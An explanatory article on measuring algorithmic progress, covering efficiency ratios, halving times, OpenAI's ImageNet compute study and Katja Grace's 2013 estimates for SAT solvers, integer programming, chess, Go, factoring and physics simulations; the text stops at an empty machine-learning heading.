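# Measuring the rate of algorithmic progress: OpenAI's ImageNet study and Katja Grace's six domains

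## What is measured, and how a rate is calculated

Algorithmic progress is improvement in computing that comes from better methods, with the amount and speed of the hardware held constant. A chess program can get stronger because it runs on a faster machine or because it has a better way to search through possible moves, but only the better search counts as algorithmic progress. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) care about the difference because hardware and methods come from different sources and need not keep improving at the same rate.

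Two studies brought the measurement of algorithmic progress into AI forecasting. Katja Grace wrote the first as a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. She expected that the smartest minds would one day be software, and wanted to know how fast software improves. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) estimated that the gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as the gains from hardware. Seven years later, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), by two OpenAI researchers, found that the computation needed to match a famous 2012 result in image recognition had fallen 44-fold by 2019.

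Researchers have published many more estimates since. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites figures ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Because the estimates vary so widely, it is important to be exact about what each researcher counted.

### One job, two programs

Suppose a computer has to put 1,000 filenames in alphabetical order. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, give ½(n² + n) as a possible number of steps for sorting n names, or 500,500 steps here. A better method needs roughly n log n steps, or about 10,000 (taking the logarithm to base 2 and ignoring constants). It produces the same sorted list on the same machine. The efficiency factor is the work the old method needs divided by the work the new one needs, here about 50.

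The improvement factor depends on the size of the job. With a million names, the simple method needs about 500 billion steps and the better one about 20 million, so the factor is 25,000. For nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored item most similar to a given one, Sherry and Thompson found that the factor grew from 15 to about 4 million as the number of items rose from a hundred to a hundred million.

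To compare methods of training neural networks, researchers pick a score, called the performance threshold, and measure how much computation each method uses to reach it. They need a threshold because a network learns an approximate solution, and they need to measure the computation because nobody can work out on paper how many steps training will take. Sorting, by contrast, has a right answer and a formula for the number of steps.

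The most important threshold here is a level of accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Its standard version has about 1.28 million training pictures sorted into 1,000 categories, such as breeds of dog and types of vehicle. After training, a program is given new pictures and ranks the categories by how likely each one is. Its top-5 accuracy is the share of pictures for which the correct category is among the five it ranks highest. AlexNet is the neural network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton presented in 2012, and its success on ImageNet started the current wave of interest in neural networks. Hernandez and Brown took 79.1% top-5 accuracy as AlexNet's level and asked how little computation later networks needed in training to reach it.

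### A cheaper result or a better one

A better method lets its user get the old result for less, or a better result for the same spending. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call these the access effect and the performance effect. On a graph with spending along the bottom and performance up the side, a better method shifts the curve. The horizontal gap between the old and new curves is the saving, and the vertical gap is the gain in performance.

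How the two gaps relate depends on how steep the curve is. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, write the relation as C = k log F + b, where C is a model's capability on a scale built from many tests, F is the computation used in training, k is how much capability rises per unit of log F, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb, capability rises by Δb for the same computation, and the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Their central values are a Δb of about 0.3 a year and a k of 0.168, so the computation needed falls about sixfold a year, with a range from no fall to fiftyfold.

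A sixfold saving is easy to understand, while almost nobody has a feel for 0.3 units of capability. This is the main reason to measure progress by the resources needed to reach a given result. Gains in percentage points are also hard to interpret. Hernandez and Brown point out that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is far more impressive than going from 89% to 94%, though both are gains of five points. The first cuts errors by a factor of about 500, and the second cuts them by less than half. Grace makes a similar point about machine translation, where one more point of accuracy arguably adds much more to the usefulness of a program that is 90% right than to that of one that is 30% right.

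Game-playing programs can be compared by Elo rating. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will do against each other. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score per game of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), with a draw counting as half a win. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 200 gives 76%. Grace reports that a Go program of middling strength wins about 65% of its games against a copy of itself with half the computing power, so doubling the hardware adds about 100 points at that level. It adds fewer at higher levels. Elo points therefore don't directly measure computing requirements either, and to convert them a researcher must first find out how many points a doubling adds.

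Whether progress seems to be speeding up can depend on the choice of scale. If a chess program's speed keeps doubling, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially, while its Elo rating rises roughly linearly.

Ratios of the work required avoid much of this because the units cancel. Halving the work means the same thing in sorting as in translation. In the web article that accompanied its study, OpenAI could therefore compare efficiency trends from unrelated fields: a doubling every 10 months for DNA sequencing, every 6 years for solar energy and every 2 years for the density of transistors on a chip. The transistor trend is Moore's law, which most studies of algorithmic progress use as the yardstick for hardware. At that rate, density grows by a factor of about 11 over seven years. A ratio still depends on the threshold at which the researcher measures it, so ratios from different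 tasks are comparable only in their units.

### Operations, running time and money

Researchers measure the resources a program uses in three ways. The narrowest measure is the number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. This count doesn't depend on hardware, because a multiplication counts as one operation on any chip. It also leaves out some real software gains. Hernandez and Brown don't count gains from programs that keep a chip busier or that manage with less precise, and so faster, arithmetic.

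Running time does include those gains, and a researcher can exclude the effect of hardware by running everything on one machine. Grace had running times from competitions in Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. The organisers used the same processors in 2007 and 2009, but in 2011 they switched to a newer processor with more memory, so shorter times from then on could be partly due to the hardware.

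Buyers care about cost in money, which combines the effects of chip prices and algorithms. Pilz and colleagues separate the two. Chip prices determine how many operations a dollar buys, and algorithms determine how much performance those operations yield. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) roughly estimates that each year a dollar buys about 1.3 times as many operations and each operation yields about 3 times as much performance. Together, these gains make a given result almost four times cheaper every year.

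Over short periods, the price of training can fall much faster than algorithms improve. In DAWNBench, a contest for quick and cheap training, entrants cut the cost of reaching 92.9% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year, a factor of 184. Hernandez and Brown found that the number of operations needed for that accuracy had fallen only tenfold in about four years. Better chips, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of the hardware also lowered the contest's prices, so the factor of 184 greatly overstates algorithmic progress.

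Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model once, whereas running a model takes more operations every time somebody uses it. Hernandez and Brown measured training compute because they were more interested in which systems people could build than in what those systems cost to run. They also briefly checked the compute needed to run a model, and found that five years after AlexNet, a network called ShuffleNet matched it with an 18th of the operations per picture.

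The price of using a language model is often easier to find than the cost of training it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) starts with the falling prices of models that anyone may download and host, where competition keeps profit margins thin, and divides out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining decline is about threefold a year, which the paper interprets as the contribution of algorithms. This rate applies to running models, and training costs have probably not fallen at exactly the same rate.

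### From a factor to a rate

An efficiency factor means little without the time it took. If the cost of reaching a threshold falls by a factor G in T months, then

halving time = T × ln 2 / ln G

yearly factor = 2^(12 / halving time)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The halving time is how long it takes for the computation needed to fall by half. Some papers call the same number the doubling time of efficiency.

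If a job needs a hundredth of the computation it needed ten years ago, G is 100 and T is 120 months. The halving time is then 120 × 0.693 / 4.605, or about 18 months, and the yearly factor is 2^(12/18), or about 1.59. Compounded over ten years, this yearly factor gives roughly 100, which matches G.

| Halving time | Yearly factor | Fall in cost per year | Factor over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
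| 24 months | 1.41 | 29% | 32 |
| 16 months | 1.68 | 41% | 181 |
| 12 months | 2.00 | 50% | 1,024 |
| 8 months | 2.83 | 65% | 32,768 |

Small differences in halving time compound into large differences in efficiency over a decade, which is a good reason to distrust long extrapolations from short records. Percentages can also mislead, because the same halving time gives different figures for the growth in efficiency and the fall in the compute needed. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, convert a halving time of 16 months into efficiency growth of 68.2% a year, which is equivalent to a 41% yearly fall in the compute needed. Yearly rates can also be converted into halving times. The threefold and sixtyfold yearly rates in *The Closing Window* correspond to halving times of about 7.6 months and 2 months.

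The formula uses only the first and last points of a record, so its result can differ slightly from a published figure. For a 44-fold fall over seven years, it gives a halving time of 15.4 months, while Hernandez and Brown report 16.

### Sharing out the credit

Gains from hardware and gains from algorithms multiply. If a laboratory can run 100 times as many operations as it could ten years ago, and its methods need a tenth as many operations for the same result, it can achieve what would have taken 1,000 times as many operations with the old methods. Effective compute is the actual amount of computation multiplied by the factor by which efficiency has improved since a base year. OpenAI compares this to adjusting money for inflation, since a given amount of computation accomplished more in 2019 than in 2012.

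Logarithms can divide the credit for the 1,000 between hardware and algorithms, because they turn multiplication into addition. In powers of ten, hardware contributes 2 and algorithms contribute 1 of the total of 3, so algorithms get a third of the credit. Ordinary subtraction doesn't work here. The laboratory would have only 100 without the better methods, a loss of 900, and only 10 without the extra hardware, a loss of 990, and these losses add up to far more than 1,000.

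Researchers also use logarithms to divide the credit among individual inventions. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimate that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, gave a sevenfold saving in compute, out of a total of about 20,000-fold from all algorithms over nine years. Log 7 divided by log 20,000 is about 0.2, so the transformer accounts for about a fifth of the progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) credits two innovations with 88% of its estimated gains, which is also a share of logarithms.

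### Four ways to get the numbers

The most direct method is the re-run, in which a researcher runs old and new programs on the same machine and the same problems. It requires old programs that still work and problems that both the old and new programs can finish.

When nobody can repeat the old contests, researchers can estimate how much of the total improvement came from hardware and attribute the rest to software. Grace used this residual method for chess and Go. Any error in the hardware estimate also makes the software estimate wrong.

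Hernandez and Brown retrained a series of published networks and counted the operations each one used to reach AlexNet's accuracy. The counting is simple, but the result depends on the single accuracy score chosen as the threshold.

Erdil and Besiroglu used other people's published results to fit a formula that predicts accuracy from computation, data and the year of publication. They attribute the difference to algorithms when later models do better than their computation and data would predict.

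## Grace's 2013 study: solvers compared on the same problems

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) released Grace's report in August 2013. In its announcement, *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*, MIRI said it wanted the data to shed light on "intelligence explosion microeconomics". An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which software becomes good enough at research to improve itself, and each improvement makes the next one come sooner. The microeconomics is the question of how much improvement a given amount of research effort produces. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI had published a report on this question earlier in 2013. According to *New report*, the post that introduced it, he wanted people who propose theories of the explosion to state how those theories relate to historical experience, so that evidence could rule some of them out.

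Besides the speed of improvement, Grace wanted to know whether it is smooth or comes in jumps, and how much of it comes from large insights and how much from later tinkering. She reasoned that if algorithms reliably become twice as good in half a year to five years, an intelligence explosion might take that long too. She put only limited weight on this inference. Researchers that are themselves software might be more productive than human ones, and advanced AI would probably attract far more investment, so past rates could be a poor guide. She also had little information on how much work had gone into each improvement, and mostly recorded the results.

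Grace called the paper "a collection of first glances". The economist Robin Hanson quoted an early draft in *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* on Overcoming Bias and gave its title as "Assorted evidence on algorithmic progress", which also fits the finished report. The evidence is cleanest in two domains, Boolean satisfiability and mixed integer programming. In both, someone had run successive generations of software on the same problems, using constant or nearly constant hardware.

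### Boolean satisfiability

A program for Boolean satisfiability (SAT) has to find true and false values for the variables in a logical formula that make the formula true, or prove that none exist. For example, the formula "(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C)" is true when A and C are true and B is false. Three variables have only eight combinations of values, but a hundred have about 10^30, so a useful program has to rule out huge numbers of combinations without trying them. Engineers can translate practical questions into such formulas, for example whether a circuit can ever give a wrong output.

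Researchers have held a SAT competition every year or two since 2002. The organisers run each program on a large set of formulas, called instances, and publish the processing time of every attempt. Some instances come from industry, some are handcrafted, and some are randomly generated. Grace used data from the 2007, 2009 and 2011 competitions, which gave her 190,074 timings on 3,015 instances.

Grace could not use most of these timings because the organisers changed many of the instances each time. Of the 1,294 industrial and handcrafted instances, only 279 appeared in more than one competition. She concentrated on the 189 that appeared in two consecutive competitions and had been solved by at least one program. For each instance, she divided the fastest time in the later year by the fastest time in the earlier year. A ratio of 0.5 means that the fastest program took half as long as the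 fastest one two years before.

| | 2007–2009 | 2009–2011 | Both periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ratio of later to earlier time | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Reduction in time per year | 13% | 36% | 19% |

Each period lasted two years, so the square roots of the ratios give the yearly reductions. The square root of 0.65 is about 0.81, which means 19% less time each year. At that rate, the time halves about every 39 months, considerably longer than the two years of Moore's law.

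Grace found that the ratios behind this average were spread almost evenly between zero and one. About 6% of instances changed by less than 1%, and a few took two to ten times longer in the later year, presumably because the program that had done best on them before didn't compete again.

The processors changed in 2011, so only the 2007–2009 comparison held the hardware constant. The new machines had a slightly slower clock (2.67 GHz instead of 3.00) but 16 times the main memory and four times the cache. Grace thought the jump from 13% to 36% was probably too big for the new machines to explain. Still, only the 13% figure is free of hardware gains, and it corresponds to a halving time of almost five years.

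Solving times fell more for hard instances than for easy ones. They fell by 9% a year for instances that had taken under a second, 14% for those that had taken between 1 and 100 seconds, and 24% for those that had taken over 100 seconds. This interested Grace because it bears on whether progress accelerates. If hard problems gain the most, progress on any one problem should slow as that problem gets easier. The 2009–2011 comparison contained a larger share of slow instances, but this can't fully explain its faster progress, because solving times in all three ranges of difficulty fell more than they had in 2007–2009.

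For the random instances, the organisers drew new formulas from the same distributions each time, so Grace had to compare types of formula instead of individual ones. About half the formulas of each type have a solution, and these take a very different amount of time from the rest, so the median time can vary widely depending on which group it falls in. She used the 25th and 75th percentiles instead, and found that times fell by 12% a year at the 25th and by 29% at the 75th.

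The results on random instances also helped check whether programmers had tuned their programs to the test. The organisers publish their instances, so a programmer could tune a program to formulas that might be reused, but not to random formulas that haven't been generated yet. Grace wrote that progress was greater on the random instances and concluded that tuning had little effect. Her figures show greater progress on the random instances only at the 75th percentile. Otherwise, progress was 12% a year on those instances, compared with 19% on the industrial and handcrafted ones.

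Her summary contains a bigger mismatch. It gives the progress in SAT competitions as 5–15% a year, "depending on the type of problem". MIRI repeated this range in its announcement, and it is probably the figure most readers remember. The range includes the 13% from the years of constant hardware and the 12% from the easier random formulas, but not the overall 19% or the 29%. Converting to speed makes the mismatch worse, since 19% less time means about 24% more speed. Grace doesn't explain the difference, so the detailed results are safer to use.

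### Why the averaging rule matters

All of these numbers depend on how one averages the improvements on many instances. Suppose the time to solve one instance falls from 1 second to 0.5 seconds, and the time to solve another falls from 1,000 seconds to 100. The total time falls from 1,001 seconds to 100.5, or about 10% of what it was. The ratios of new time to old are 0.5 and 0.1, and their mean is 0.30. So the programs have become about ten times as fast if one compares total times, or a bit more than three times as fast if one averages the ratios.

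The total and the mean ratio measure different things. The total depends almost entirely on the hard instance, and would barely change if the programs had not improved on the easy one. The mean ratio gives both instances equal weight. It is the right measure for somebody who has a thousand of the easy instances to solve for every hard one, so that the old programs spent 1,000 seconds on each kind. The new programs would need 500 seconds for the easy instances and 100 for the hard one, which is 600 seconds instead of 2,000, or a ratio of 0.30 again.

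Grace chose the mean ratio because solution times in the competitions covered about six orders of magnitude, from well under a millisecond to thousands of seconds. The total time would have depended mostly on the few slowest instances, and the organisers evidently thought the others mattered too.

Grace also noticed that her rule tends to underestimate progress. Solution times depend partly on luck, and the rule gives too much weight to instances that happened to go quickly in the earlier year. For example, if two instances each take either 5 or 20 seconds depending on luck, and the programs don't improve, one instance might go from 5 seconds to 20, a ratio of 4, while the other goes from 20 to 5, a ratio of 0.25. The mean ratio is about 2.1, which makes the programs look about half as fast as before. Grace therefore regarded her rates as underestimates, especially where times vary a lot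 for reasons unrelated to the quality of the programs.

The same luck may explain some of the difference between easy and hard instances. An instance solved unusually quickly in one competition will probably take longer in the next, and one solved unusually slowly will probably take less time. Among the random types, those that started below one second at the 25th percentile took 57% longer two years later on average, while those that started above 100 seconds fell to about an eighth of their earlier time. Programmers are unlikely to have made their software that much worse at easy formulas. The pattern disappeared at the 75th percentile.

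### Instances chosen afterwards

SAT researchers had been used to much larger speedups. João Marques-Silva, a computer scientist in the field, collected solution times going back to 1994. One of his instances, bf1355-638, took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994, 0.11 seconds in 1996 and 0.01 seconds in 2001, a speedup of about 180,000 times in seven years. At the average rate in Grace's competition data, the speedup over seven years would be about 4.5 times.

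Marques-Silva picked his instances to illustrate how quickly SAT programs had improved, and someone doing that will naturally pick ones that went from impossible to trivial. Grace trusted competitions more because their organisers choose instances before anyone knows the results. It is also unclear what hardware Marques-Silva used. He later published another set of timings for programs from different years, and for two of the three instances that appear in both sets, the times for matching years disagree. In the later set, a 1994 program takes only 311 seconds on bf1355-638.

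Even on these hand-picked instances, most of the improvement came in the early years. On several of them, a leading program from 2008 was slower than one from 2003, and no program in either set could solve the instance c6288.

However, the competition averages leave out the kind of progress behind the largest gains in Marques-Silva's records, where an instance went from exceeding the time limit to being solvable in a modest amount of time. Grace excluded time-outs from her averages so that changes in which problems were feasible wouldn't distort them. An instance that no program could finish in 2007 and that some program finished in ten seconds in 2009 therefore added nothing to her rate, which measures how much faster programs became on problems they could already solve.

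### Mixed integer programming

*MIPLIB 2010* (Koch, Achterberg and colleagues, 2011) defines a mixed integer program (MIP) as a problem of minimising a linear quantity, such as total cost, subject to linear constraints, where some of the variables must be whole numbers. A delivery company deciding how many lorries to buy and how much fuel to order faces such a problem. It can order 812.4 litres of fuel but can't buy 3.5 lorries, and rounding up or down may give a plan that is too expensive or doesn't work.

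A MIP solver usually begins by ignoring the whole-number requirement, which leaves an easier problem called a linear program. If the cheapest plan then uses 3.5 lorries, the solver splits the problem into one version with at most 3 lorries and another with at least 4, and works on both. It abandons a version if the cheapest plan there, with fractions allowed, costs more than a whole-number plan it has already found. The number of versions can grow very quickly. Koch and colleagues point out that some problems with only 60 variables are extremely hard, while solvers can finish others with more than 100,000 in under a minute, so size is a poor guide to difficulty and progress has to be measured on a large collection of problems.

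Grace relied on such a measurement by Robert Bixby, a mathematician who later headed Gurobi, which sells a MIP solver. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) describes the test. In late 2007, Bixby took twelve versions of CPLEX, an older commercial solver, from version 1.2 (1991) to version 11 (2007), and recompiled them for a set of identical computers. He then ran every version on every problem in the collection and stopped any run that reached 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours.

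The problems came from companies and universities. In his 2015 slides, *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, Bixby explains that he started with a library of 2,791 problems and removed more than 500 easy ones, about 350 duplicates and 22 whose underlying linear programs were too hard. He and Grace both say 1,852 remained. Bixby's 2012 history gives 1,892, but the difference doesn't matter in practice.

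To get a rate, Bixby compared each version with the next. For every problem that at least one of the two had solved, he computed the ratio of their times, and he then took the geometric mean of these ratios (the nth root of the product of n numbers). Multiplying the means together gave a total speedup of about 29,500 times over 16 years, or 1.9 times a year, so Grace reported that MIP algorithms had roughly doubled in speed every year.

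Geometric means suit this purpose well. In the example with the 5-second and 20-second instances, the geometric mean of 4 and 0.25 is 1, which correctly shows no progress. Geometric means also limit the effect of extreme results, which are common in MIP. *1000X MIP Tricks* (Bixby, 2012) describes a problem whose solution time fell from over 10,000 seconds to 0.01 seconds after his team added one trick, though the trick sped up the typical problem it affected by only about 1%. A millionfold speedup on one problem would raise the geometric mean about fourfold in a set of ten problems, but by less than 1% in a set of 1,852.

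Bixby continued the series with Gurobi. In public benchmarks, the first version of Gurobi, released in 2009, was about as fast as CPLEX 11, so he multiplied the earlier total by Gurobi's later gains. By 2012 Gurobi had become 16.2 times faster, for a combined speedup of 475,000-fold since 1991. He estimated that machines improved 2,000-fold over the same period.

Hernandez and Brown plotted this longer record against each version's release date and found that speed doubled every 13 months. They considered the trend surprisingly consistent, though they noted that averaging over many problems of varying difficulty smooths any trend. Progress was less even from one release to the next. CPLEX 6.5, released in 1998, was more than ten times as fast as the version before it. On a logarithmic scale, that release accounts for over a fifth of CPLEX's total gain.

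According to Bixby, mathematicians had spent thirty years developing ideas for solving MIPs before that release, and the commercial programs had used almost none of them. In 1998 the CPLEX developers went through the backlog and added as many as they could. Cutting planes, which are extra constraints that exclude fractional plans without excluding any whole-number ones, contributed the most. George Dantzig and two colleagues had used them in 1954. The yearly doubling therefore reflects when better methods reached customers, and the discoveries behind them came much less regularly.

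A trend like this also may not continue. Linear programming made similar progress between 1988 and 2004, when better algorithms alone made one solver about 3,300 times faster, compared with a 1,600-fold speedup from better machines. Bixby wrote in 2012 that the standard algorithms had essentially not improved since 2004.

### How far to trust the doubling

The time limit makes the measured speedup too small. If an old version would have needed 300,000 seconds for a problem and a new one needs 3,000, the true speedup is 100, but the old version's time goes into the record as 30,000 and the speedup as 10. Older and weaker versions ran into the limit more often, so Hernandez and Brown regarded the overall estimate as conservative and expected it to be sensitive to the choice of limit. (They describe the measure as the total time spent on all problems. Bixby's own account, with geometric means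 of ratios, is the one to follow, and as the example with two instances shows, the difference can be large.)

Other features of the test could push the figure up. Hernandez and Brown point out that Bixby had a commercial incentive to show a lot of progress because he headed a company that sells solvers. He also chose the problems and took out the easy ones, where there was little time left to save. Koch and colleagues, who include Bixby and developers from several solver companies, warn that people mostly experiment with problems they can handle, so developers tend to tune their programs to problems that are already solvable. A customer with a new and unusual problem might see much less than a doubling every year.

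The total is also approximate. Bixby called the CPLEX figure a projection because he obtained it by multiplying the speedups between successive versions, each measured on a somewhat different set of solved problems. His figure for Gurobi's speedup from version 1.0 to version 5.0 also changed, from 16.2 times in 2012 to 12.8 times in 2015. This difference hardly affects the yearly rate, because by then the series covered 24 years and a total speedup of over a million times, or a factor of about 1.8 a year.

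None of these doubts is big enough to turn a factor in the hundreds of thousands into a small one, and some public evidence points the same way. Koch and colleagues followed 60 problems that researchers had collected in 2003. At the start, 35 of them had no known optimal solution, and by the end of 2010 only 4 still had none, though faster computers contributed to this.

It is still unclear why MIP solvers improved so much faster than SAT programs. Part of the gap comes from the averaging. If SAT ratios were spread evenly between zero and one, which is roughly what Grace found apart from the instances that got slower, their ordinary mean would be 0.50 but their geometric mean only 0.37. Bixby's rate for CPLEX corresponds to a ratio of 0.28 over two years. Bixby also counted problems that went from unsolved to solved, though this meant recording the unsolved ones as 30,000 seconds, while Grace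 left them out. The rest of the gap may well be real. MIP developers had three decades of unused mathematics to draw on, and Grace's SAT results covered only four years, which is too short to tell whether SAT programs ever made a jump like the one MIP solvers made in 1998.

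## Grace's 2013 study: games, factoring, physics and the overall estimate

For satisfiability and integer programming, Grace could compare programs on the same or nearly the same machines. In her other domains, such as chess and Go, programs got better while computers got faster, and the records show only the combined result. So she used the residual method, subtracting an estimate of the hardware contribution and crediting the rest to software. She reasoned that even when we don't know which machine a program ran on, we know roughly how fast hardware improves and can often assume that people used the best available.

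### Chess

Grace found that the best chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. Her main source was the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list, where the top year-end rating rose fairly smoothly at that rate from 1985 to 2007. An older estimate put the gain at about 40 points a year from 1960 to 1994.

To split the 50 points, she needed to know how many points faster hardware adds. A chess program searches through possible moves and replies, and each extra level of search multiplies the number of positions it has to examine. David Levy and Monty Newborn, who wrote a book on computer chess, estimated that a program needs about six times the speed to search one level deeper. In the 1970s Ken Thompson played versions of his chess machine Belle against each other at different depths, and found that each extra level added about 200 points for ratings between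 1,400 and 2,000. A sixfold speedup is about 2.6 doublings, so each doubling of speed added about 77 points. Above 2,000, roughly the rating of the best programs in 1980, each extra level added less, but Grace found no figures for how quickly the gains shrank.

For modern programs, Grace used a change of machines in 2008, when the Swedish association moved from a single 1.2 GHz processor to a 2.4 GHz chip with four cores and a 64-bit operating system. Ratings rose by 120 points on average. Comparisons of the program Rybka on another rating list suggested that doubling the number of processors adds 30 to 60 points and that moving to 64 bits adds about 30. Going from one core to four is two doublings, so these two changes would together add 90 to 150 points. Grace therefore estimated that doubling the clock speed added 0 to 30 points. She thought her results were close to the folklore on chess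 forums, which was 60 points for doubling the speed and 40 for doubling the processors, although the folklore figure for speed is at least twice hers.

The folklore fits the Swedish results rather well. ChessBase's *Rybka, Fritz lead on the computer rating lists*, a 2008 news item from a company that sells chess software, includes ratings for four programs on both machines. The folklore predicts a gain of 140 points (60 for speed and 80 for processors), or 170 for a program that also moved to 64 bits. The three programs without that move gained 166, 130 and 124 points, an average of exactly 140, and the one that made it, Deep Rybka 3, gained 161. The ratings have error margins of between 22 and 51 points, so the exact match is luck. The match also confirms only the total, because 40 points for speed and 50 for each doubling of processors would fit just as well.

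Now the subtraction can go ahead. If speed doubles every two years, each year brings half a doubling. The table shows what is left of the 50 points for software, depending on the value of a doubling. (This is arithmetic on Grace's figures. She didn't publish the calculation herself.)

| Elo points per doubling of speed | Hardware, points a year | Software, points a year | Software gain as a share of hardware gain |
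|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 | 35 | 233% |
| 50 | 25 | 25 | 100% |
| 60 | 30 | 20 | 67% |
| 77 | 39 | 11 | 29% |

Raising the value of a doubling from 30 points to 60 cuts software's share of the total progress from 70% to 40%. The software gain is 50 to 100% as large as the hardware gain only if a doubling is worth between 50 and 67 points, and Grace's evidence ranges from roughly zero to 77. She described the estimates as "very noisy" but consistent with hardware causing about half of the progress.

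A single value is unlikely to hold for all four decades. If each doubling added fewer points as programs got stronger, and total progress stayed at 50 points a year, software must have contributed more in later years.

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, plotted the ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 against the computing power each one used. A tenfold increase in power was associated with 242 more Elo points, or about 73 per doubling, and computing power explained 88% of the variation in ratings. But the old programs ran on slow machines and the new ones on fast machines, so the fitted line also includes the effect of software improvements made over the same years. They acknowledge this when they count "the algorithm changes needed to harness" the extra power as part of computing's contribution. Hardware alone therefore probably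 added fewer than 73 points per doubling.

Their data does support the other assumption in the subtraction. The number of positions that chess programs examined per second grew by 38% a year, which means a doubling about every 2.2 years. (More efficient code also raises this number, so it isn't purely a measure of hardware.)

The Swedish list didn't follow such a smooth trend. ChessBase says people had criticised the association for testing on outdated computers, and in 2008 it was still using the 1.2 GHz processor. The hardware behind the ratings therefore improved in occasional steps, so the assumption that everyone uses the best available machine is wrong for Grace's main source. The 2008 step coincided with a new version of Rybka, and together they raised the top rating by 302 points. On the old machine, the new Rybka was 141 points better than the previous one, and the new machine added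 the other 161. This separates the effects of software and hardware much more cleanly than the subtraction does, but it covers only one change of each.

Better software certainly contributed something to progress in chess. Levy and Newborn had tried to show that deeper search explained the entire rise in ratings from 1978 to 1989, and better software none of it. Grace found this implausible because, on equal hardware, the best program of 2006 was about 200 points weaker than a later version of the same program. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, one of several later tests, attributes 50–70% of recent chess progress to algorithms.

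Grace also looked for jumps, and found that progress had been smooth on the scale of years since the 1960s, but that almost all the gains after 2006 came at once in 2008. Robert Houdart, whose program Houdini was then the strongest, said that it owed much to open-source programs. If open code had sped up the whole field, the ratings should have risen faster, but Grace saw no sign of this. The ratings from those years are poor evidence either way. On one list, all the leading programs dropped by around 200 points at the same time in 2012, presumably because the organisers had changed their method.

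### Go

Go players measure strength in stones. A player three stones weaker than an opponent starts with about three extra stones on the board to make the game even. Grace estimated that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades.

One of her sources was the Ing Cup, a Go competition whose winning program then played strong teenage players with successively smaller handicaps. Programs improved unevenly, by a bit under one stone a year on average. In one year the handicap at which they could win fell from 17 stones to 13, and in three other years it didn't fall. Ratings from an online Go server also showed improvement of about one stone a year between 2007 and 2012.

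Grace had better evidence for the effect of hardware in Go than in chess, because other people had tested Go programs against fixed opponents while varying the amount of computation per move. They found that doubling the computation adds about 100 Elo points at middling strength and less at higher levels. If computation doubles every two years, hardware would add about 50 points a year. That is half of the yearly progress of about one stone, if a stone is worth roughly 100 points, as in European Go ratings. This matches Grace's conclusion, although she doesn't show how she converted stones into points.

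The programs in these tests used Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses moves by playing out many simulated games. According to Thompson and colleagues, Go programs began using it only in 2006. Most of the three decades Grace studied came before that, and nobody had measured how much the older programs gained from faster machines.

The assumption about hardware is also weaker than in chess. Programs on the online server could run on any machine, and their owners tended to use more powerful machines for important tournaments. Thompson and colleagues found that the computing power used by Go programs had roughly doubled every year since 1990. At that rate, hardware alone would add 100 points a year, which would account for all of the improvement. But their data includes AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that used an enormous amount of computing power to beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, so the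 rate is probably too high for the years Grace studied.

### Factoring

Factoring a number means finding smaller whole numbers that multiply to give it. This is very hard for large numbers, and some widely used encryption depends on that difficulty. Grace reported that the largest number anyone had factored with a general method grew from about 20 digits in 1970 to 222 digits, an increase of 5.5 digits a year.

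In 2017, AI Impacts, a research project Grace co-founded, revised her work in *Progress in general purpose factoring*. The revision corrects the record to 232 digits and gives a rate of 4.5 digits a year since 1970. The rate is slower mostly because of the end date. The record was set in 2009, and the revision seems to include the years up to 2017, which brought no new record. Between 1988 and 2009, the rate was about 6 digits a year.

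Better methods clearly contributed to this progress. The mathematician Carl Pomerance wrote that factoring 50-digit numbers was becoming routine in 1980, and that his quadratic sieve had doubled the feasible length by 1990. But the computing time used to set a record also rose about ten-thousand-fold between 1990 and 2010. Factoring the 232-digit number took the equivalent of almost 2,000 years on a single processor.

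Separating the two contributions requires knowing how many more digits the 1990 methods could have factored with 10,000 times the computation. Grace couldn't find a reasonable figure for this, so factoring provides no estimate of the software share. AI Impacts left the question for further research.

### Physics simulations

The physics evidence comes mainly from one graph in *A Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation*, a 2004 report for the US Department of Energy. The graph shows the effective speed of magnetic fusion simulations, with one line for hardware and others for software improvements. The two contributions look about equal. The graph came with little explanation. The report was arguing for large-scale simulation, and Grace warned that its authors had probably selected examples that showed progress.

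In a more extreme example from the same report, faster computers sped up simulations of a simple model of magnetism a thousandfold between 1970 and 1995, and better algorithms sped them up another ten-millionfold. On a logarithmic scale, the gain from algorithms was 7/3, or 233%, of the gain from hardware.

### Machine learning

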